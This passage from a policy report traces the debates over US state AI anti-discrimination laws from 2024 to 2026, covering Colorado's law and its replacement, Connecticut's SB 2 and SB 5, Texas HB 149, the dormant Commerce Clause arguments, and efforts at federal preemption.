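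Some biases can be traced. Consumer Reports described a hospital algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients but instead predicted who would spend the most on care. Independent researchers found that it was biased against Black patients. In another case, a résumé screener had identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as two top predictors of job performance. These examples show that looking for the cause can be worthwhile, though not that investigators can always find it. If bias is hard to trace after a decision, that is also a reason to test the software beforehand.

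Chamber of Progress said that Colorado should instead strengthen its existing civil rights laws, so that the same rules applied whether or not a computer was involved. In its veto request, Chamber of Progress (2024) named the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, Fair Housing Act and Equal Pay for Equal Work Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that no one had comprehensively analyzed gaps in existing law before the bill was introduced. The complaint was fair, since such an analysis could have shown which duties were new.

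Critics were largely right that discrimination by software was already illegal. Federal employment law covers practices with an unjustified unequal impact, even when the employer did not intend it. Consumer Reports agreed that civil rights and consumer protection laws "no doubt apply to AI products". Derek Mobley was suing Workday under existing law, and EPIC pointed to a woman who sued after an AI-generated score kept her from getting an apartment.

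A rejected job applicant often doesn't know that software played a part and cannot see how it worked. Consumer Reports said this made cases hard to bring. Existing laws also generally don't require an employer to assess its software before using it or tell applicants about it. The bills overlapped with existing law in the discrimination they targeted, but much less in what they required companies to do before anyone complained.

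In 2026 Connecticut told courts and agencies hearing employment discrimination cases to consider evidence of anti-bias testing, according to Petro's *Take Two (AI) Bills And Call Me In The Morning* (2026). This middle course gives employers a reason to test without imposing a general duty of care, though it still depends on someone bringing a case.

Chamber of Progress also argued that Colorado's bill would expose "essential business intelligence to competitors and customers". It made a similar complaint about Connecticut's bill, but the text only partly supports it. The bill required developers to publish a summary of the types of high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risk of discrimination. Developers had to give summaries of the training data to deployers, but not to the public, and did not have to disclose trade secrets. The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information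 thought the trade secret protection was too generous and questioned whether companies' claims would be legitimate.

These arguments are also in some tension. Investigators are more likely to find the source of a bias if they know how the system was built and tested, and Chamber of Progress wanted companies to keep that kind of information private.

### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 went through the legislature in less than four weeks, according to the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), which 16 business groups signed. To prevent conflicting state laws, the sponsors were trying to keep the bill the same as Connecticut's. The groups wrote that people in Colorado therefore had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would reach their own bill a week or two later. This made it harder for local businesses to influence the wording.

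Polis signed the bill in May 2024 despite the veto requests. He had reservations about its effect on the AI industry and urged legislators to clarify and revise it before it took effect, according to Mondaq. In an open letter, Polis, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, then promised to revise the law and "minimize unintended consequences".

A state task force reported in February 2025 that its members agreed on only a few relatively minor changes. They thought they might agree on a definition of "consequential decision" with more time. Agreement on what "algorithmic discrimination" means, and what companies should do to prevent it, depended on other unresolved issues. The members firmly disagreed about whether to include a cure period.

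Rodriguez tried to fix the law that spring with Senate Bill 25-318. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a year's delay. He suggested that deployers might only need to disclose their use of AI and that startups should be exempt from impact assessments. He said the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. Because Weiser would have had to enforce the law, his testimony supported the critics more strongly than another trade group's letter would have.

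The repair bill failed. On May 19, Shapiro (2025) wrote to Polis on behalf of the Consumer Technology Association, asking him to use a special session to delay the law until 2027. Otherwise, he argued, companies would spend the rest of the year preparing for rules that might change.

Polis called a special session for August, and Rodriguez released a substitute, the Colorado AI Sunshine Act. It dropped impact assessments, which the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) welcomed. But in a letter the next day, CTA (2025) said the draft was still unworkable. It objected to giving people a right to access and correct the data behind decisions, and to requiring disclosure of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision. CTA called both likely infeasible but didn't explain the technical problem. Legislators couldn't agree on a replacement and delayed the 2024 law until June 2026.

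That fall, lawmakers, the governor's and attorney general's offices, and industry representatives began working on another version. Their March 2026 proposal became the basis for Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Polis signed in May. The law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
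| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's work before a decision | Risk management program, impact assessment and notice | Notice |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, then correction of data and human review on request |
| Developer's information for deployers | Required | Required, with protection for trade secrets |

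The new law makes the résumé case clearer. Software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by constraining, ranking or scoring. A ranking that shapes the recruiter's choice therefore counts even if the recruiter reads the résumés. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks no longer applies if the software makes a prediction about a person, which closes much of the loophole that EPIC had complained about in Connecticut. A tool that only summarizes résumés for a human reader falls outside the law, although a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could affect who gets an interview.

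The law also sets out who is responsible, a question Chamber of Progress had raised, though it doesn't make bias easier to trace. If an automated decision leads to a lawsuit under state discrimination law, the court must divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is not liable for uses that it did not intend, market or contract for.

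Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure and review requirements. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering employers, lenders, landlords and their software suppliers.

### The rules and the xAI lawsuit

The argument over how much influence counts as material has moved to the Colorado attorney general's rulemaking. His office filed draft rules on August 11, 2026, and must adopt final ones by January 1, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft included detailed standards for material influence and human review, Byte Back (2026) reported.

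A revised draft followed on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed some of the revisions but argued that the draft's presumption about material influence still went beyond the statute. He asked that companies' obligations start at least 12 months after the rules are final. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind it later. EPIC, which had joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules, testified at the October 26 hearing.

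The rules were still in draft at the hearing, when companies had about two months before the law took effect. That makes Crenshaw's complaint about timing stronger than the general claim that the law is vague, since the statute gives several examples of material influence.

No court has decided whether the 2024 law was too vague. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, arguing partly that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. On April 27, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold and gave xAI until 28 days after final rules are adopted, for the 2024 law or any replacement, to ask for an injunction. Since the new law drops "algorithmic discrimination" and the duty of reasonable care, xAI would probably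 have to rewrite much of its complaint.

### Texas and the meaning of "intent"

Giovanni Capriglione's first Texas bill, House Bill 1709, used much of the same vocabulary as Colorado's law. Abbate said that "high-risk AI", "substantial factor" and "algorithmic discrimination" were ambiguous and could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

On March 14, 2025, Capriglione filed a much narrower replacement, House Bill 149. It removed the concept of algorithmic discrimination and instead barred people from developing or deploying AI with the "intent to discriminate". Under the bill, a disparate impact, meaning an unequal effect on a protected group, would not alone prove intent. If a résumé screener learned from old hiring records to reject more women, its developer would not break this rule unless the developer meant it to discriminate. The bill was narrower than federal employment law, which can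 cover unintentional discrimination.

NetChoice also opposed this version, complaining that an "unclear definition of 'intent'" would expose developers and deployers to liability for illegal outputs that users had prompted. For example, a user might get a chatbot to write a job advertisement that excludes older people, and the state might then accuse the developer of intending the result. The statement about disparate impact makes that less likely for discrimination claims. NetChoice's concern is more plausible for the bill's ban on intentionally developing AI to incite harm or crime, since a developer may know that some users will misuse a general-purpose system but not want them to.

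## Differing state rules and the call for a national standard

Critics' "patchwork" argument was about the combined effect of state laws, so it could hold even if each law were clear and cheap to comply with. A company usually sells the same AI product across the country. If states impose different duties, the company must either meet all of them or build the product to the strictest state's rules and sell that version everywhere, which lets one legislature decide what people in other states can buy.

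The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many state and local chambers made this case in a June 2025 letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that products would be "limited" even in states without AI rules, because companies would design a national product around other states' laws. They cited more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year and a survey in which 25% of small business owners said legal or compliance concerns kept them from using AI.

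Neither number measures well how much state laws differ. Most bills never become law, and the count included AI bills of every kind. The survey answer doesn't separate worry about differing state laws from worry about having any law.

The argument also applies to some duties more than others. If Colorado made a vendor retrain its résumé-screening model, the vendor would probably sell the retrained model everywhere. But an employer can limit its notices to people who apply for jobs in Colorado. A company can also write one impact assessment to the strictest state's standard and reuse it if other states accept it.

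### Andreessen Horowitz's division of labor

Andreessen Horowitz wanted states to have some role in AI policy. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) proposed that Congress regulate the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models, while states would enforce their consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and antitrust laws when someone used AI to cause harm. States could also run sandboxes to test new policies.

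Perault asked readers to imagine a messaging app that changed whenever its user crossed a state line. He thought differing state rules, like other compliance costs, would hurt startups most.

The member bills cover both sides of Perault's division between the use and development of AI. Discrimination in hiring is a civil rights matter, and a hospital's duties when it screens job applicants with AI concern use. The vendor's duty to document its training data concerns development. Perault's division would therefore leave states free to regulate the hospital but not necessarily the vendor, although the hospital needs the vendor's information to check for bias.

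### The dormant Commerce Clause

The firm also argued that some state AI laws might be unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws that burden that commerce. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) explained that the doctrine stops states from favoring local businesses, controlling conduct wholly outside their borders, or burdening interstate commerce excessively. Few AI bills favor local companies, so the firm based its case on out-of-state conduct and excessive burdens.

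Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court made the test harder to use when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. They could also pass at least some of the cost on to consumers.

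Perault and Ramaswamy argued AI startups often lack these choices. A developer can't easily keep a model out of one state, and someone who releases an open-source model can't control where others use it. Many AI products are free, so their makers have no price to raise. The firm also thought a company would probably break the law if it limited its risk disclosures to a single state.

This reasoning works better for general-purpose models than for most systems covered by the member bills. A vendor of hiring software signs contracts with employers and charges them, so it could raise its prices or decline to sell to those in Colorado.

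Perault and Ramaswamy also wrote that Colorado's 2024 law had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in the state, but the statute defined developers and deployers as persons doing business in Colorado, and consumers as Colorado residents. They cited a California legislative estimate that a similar bill, AB 1018, might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate was for California's local agencies, so it is weak evidence of the burden on other states.

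In September 2025 the firm said that many state AI laws imposed out-of-state costs that "far outweigh local benefits". By April 2026 it was less sure that anyone could show this in court. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) conceded that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh costs and benefits well. They also pointed out that "clearly excessive" has no agreed meaning. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, but it is unclear whether one that costs $4 would.

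They proposed that legislatures publish estimates of costs, benefits and alternatives with each AI bill, then check the results every six to twelve months. Without such evidence, they warned, courts might uphold overly costly laws or strike down useful ones. The concession was fair, but it undercuts the firm's earlier confidence about how the costs and benefits compared.

xAI's lawsuit against Colorado relied partly on the dormant Commerce Clause. The court has not ruled on that argument because it put the case on hold.

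### Matching laws or experiments

According to Pluribus News, members of the working group replied that the common definitions they sought would make state laws "interoperable", so that a company could reuse much of its compliance work across states. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, a member, conceded that a patchwork was "less than ideal". He would have preferred federal and international rules but didn't think the Trump administration was interested in them.

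State privacy regulators thought cooperation had already worked in their field. In the June letter *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency and six state attorneys general called fears of a patchwork "overstated". They wrote that state privacy laws were "remarkably consistent" because states had deliberately worked together. Nearly 20 states had followed California's 2018 privacy law with their own. The signers enforce these laws, however, and gave no figures for what the remaining differences cost companies.

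AI bills proved harder to keep consistent across states. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum testified that Connecticut's 2025 bill was "significantly more expansive" than the previous year's version. She listed where it differed from other states' approaches and suggested borrowing from Colorado and Virginia, according to the Connecticut General Assembly. Her criticism is strong evidence against the working group's reply, because the Forum had convened the group, which Maroney, the bill's author, chaired.

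At the same hearing, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, acknowledged that Connecticut lawmakers had shared information with other states. But coordination had annoyed businesses in 2024, when Colorado's sponsors followed Connecticut's text.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology defended differences among state AI laws. He wanted states to try several kinds of law and find out "what works best". He saw the patchwork argument as a way to stop states from acting as "laboratories of democracy".

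Scherer's defense is hard to combine with the working group's, because the differences between state laws that help states learn from experiments also raise companies' costs. In their letter, the privacy regulators praised consistent privacy laws but also called for "diverse regulatory approaches" to AI. Experiments also have to run long enough for someone to measure the results, and Colorado's 2024 law produced none because it never took effect.

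### Connecticut's Senate Bill 2

Maroney's Senate Bill 2 passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked House Speaker Matt Ritter not to take it up, partly because small businesses feared a patchwork of state AI laws. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto, and Ritter never called a vote. Some reports wrongly say that Lamont vetoed the bill.

In 2024, opponents argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate AI. CT Mirror reported that this argument had "all but disappeared" in Connecticut by the February 2025 hearing because of Donald Trump's election. Martin Looney, the state Senate president, said the election had made federal action impossible for four years and left the matter to the states.

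Dan O'Keefe, Lamont's top economic adviser, did not dispute this but objected that Connecticut had only 1% of the country's population and would be the first state in its region to act. He preferred a regional approach and feared that companies would leave the state instead of complying. Ritter also wanted more states to move first, saying "Colorado's not enough."

Maroney pointed out that Virginia had passed a bill and that Rhode Island, New York and Massachusetts were considering their own. He had also told Pluribus News that the bills were "not punitive" and that companies would save money by building products correctly the first time. If every state waited for others, as O'Keefe's reasoning seemed to suggest, none would act. But the worry about acting alone was reasonable, and became more so when Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill a month later.

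In May 2025 Maroney removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination from his AI bill. The new version focused on telling people about AI, safety incentives and worker training, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) explained that businesses would have to tell people when they used AI to make consequential decisions about them.

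The Senate passed the rewritten bill in mid-May. In *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain*, the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) recognized the "significant changes" but still worried about the cost of human review after adverse decisions. The bill died in the House after Lamont again threatened a veto. Maroney had given up the duties that critics attacked most, so Lamont probably objected to more than those duties.

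In *Connecticut Legislative AI, Data Privacy Updates* (2026), CBIA warned its members that little-noticed Connecticut amendments from 2025 required many consumer-facing businesses that use algorithmic decision-making to publish disclosures and conduct impact assessments starting in July 2026.

### Senate Bill 5

In 2026 Maroney gave up on a single framework for high-risk AI. His new bill, Senate Bill 5, combined separate rules on several subjects in 39 sections. It passed the House 131–17 and the Senate 32–4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026), and Lamont signed it in late May. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes its main requirements:

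| Subject | Main requirement | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, promotion, discipline and firing | Employers disclose their use of an automated tool, its purpose and the personal data it uses | October 2027 |
| Companion chatbots | Operators disclose that the chatbot is not human, respond to signs of self-harm and protect minors | January 2027 |
| Social media | Platforms get a parent's consent before giving minors personalized feeds | January 2028 |
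| AI-generated content | Providers with over 1 million monthly users attach data about its origin | October 2026 |
| The most powerful AI models | Developers may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks | October 2026 |
| Mass layoffs | Employers tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI | October 2026 |

SB 5's employment rules are the closest to the working group's shared design, but much narrower. They cover tools that "meaningfully alter" an employment decision and don't apply to loans, housing or medical care. A hospital will have to tell job applicants about its screening software, but the law doesn't require it to test the software for bias. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that the law doesn't address "algorithmic discrimination".

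NetChoice still asked Lamont to veto the bill. Most of the constitutional argument in NetChoice (2026) concerned social media and chatbots. For example, NetChoice said the bill would violate the First Amendment by requiring platforms to show a state-written health warning across 75% of the screen for 30 seconds. It also argued that existing consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws covered much of the bill.

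NetChoice complained that a company would have to obey Connecticut, Colorado, Texas and California law at once, and that many of the duties "directly conflict". It didn't name any two duties that a company couldn't meet together. Its examples mostly concerned different subjects, such as powerful models in Connecticut and watermarks in California, and the extra work of following several such laws doesn't make them contradictory.

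In its May 6 letter, NetChoice cited the algorithmic discrimination rules in Colorado's 2024 law as an example. Those rules had not taken effect, and Colorado replaced them eight days after the letter.

NetChoice also warned that employers would abandon software designed to reduce bias, because under SB 5, using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. But the law also lets courts consider anti-bias testing, which makes employers less likely to abandon such software.

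The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, called the state laws an "increasingly inconsistent" patchwork. Colorado and Connecticut have moved closer together, however, since both now rely mainly on disclosure. Colorado's replacement law still covers more kinds of decisions than Connecticut's and gives rejected applicants more rights. An employer in both states could offer Colorado's protections everywhere, but it would have to check that its notices met each state's requirements.

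CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) also opposed the employment rules, but said CBIA had helped clarify which technologies they covered, protect trade secrets and leave enforcement to the attorney general instead of private lawsuits. CBIA said it had also helped confine the whistleblower rules to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

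That is the association's own account of its influence, but the Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the law protects trade secrets and limits private suits over employment tools. CBIA wrote that minors could sue over violations of the chatbot rules, whereas the Forum described enforcement only by the attorney general.

### The federal moratorium and the executive order

While Connecticut was rewriting SB 2 in May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The US Chamber's coalition supported it, saying a pause would give Congress time to consider national rules. Perault had raised a temporary moratorium as an option in February.

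Members of the working group organized against the ten-year moratorium. Maryland Senator Katie Fry Hester contacted Republicans who had signed the group's open letter and argued that states should be "laboratories of innovation" for governing AI, according to Privacy Daily. Virginia's Michelle Lopes Maldonado thought ten years was too long for such a fast-moving technology. Colorado Governor Jared Polis, however, signaled support for the moratorium.

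Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the case for preemption would be better if Congress had passed its own AI legislation. The lack of a federal law was a serious weakness in the proposed moratorium, because the argument against a patchwork of state rules supports replacing them with one national rule, and the moratorium would have blocked them without replacing them. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

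President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without action from Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

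Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. An executive order alone cannot do so, but lawsuits like xAI's, which the Justice Department joined, and the loss of funding can pressure a state. Connecticut passed SB 5 despite the president's order (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's were "impliedly preempted" where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement could show how the commission interprets the law, but it would not bind a court.

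### Preemption in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill in June. The bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

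On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill would set national standards for developers of the most advanced models, which its summary described as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still apply general laws, regulate deployers and protect minors.

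This division resembles the one Perault proposed. It would leave most of the member bills' rules for employers, lenders and landlords in place, because those companies are deployers. The vendor's duties are less certain to remain, because a court might treat a requirement to tell employers about a tool's risks as a new transparency duty for developers.

In November, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. Deciding which laws are more protective could be difficult when one state requires better notices and another requires more testing.

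As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that generally preempts state AI laws. Democrats will control the House from January, and the leading bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. The rewritten bill would set a common minimum, but companies would still have to comply with the strictest states' rules, which is the problem the US Chamber wanted Congress to solve.
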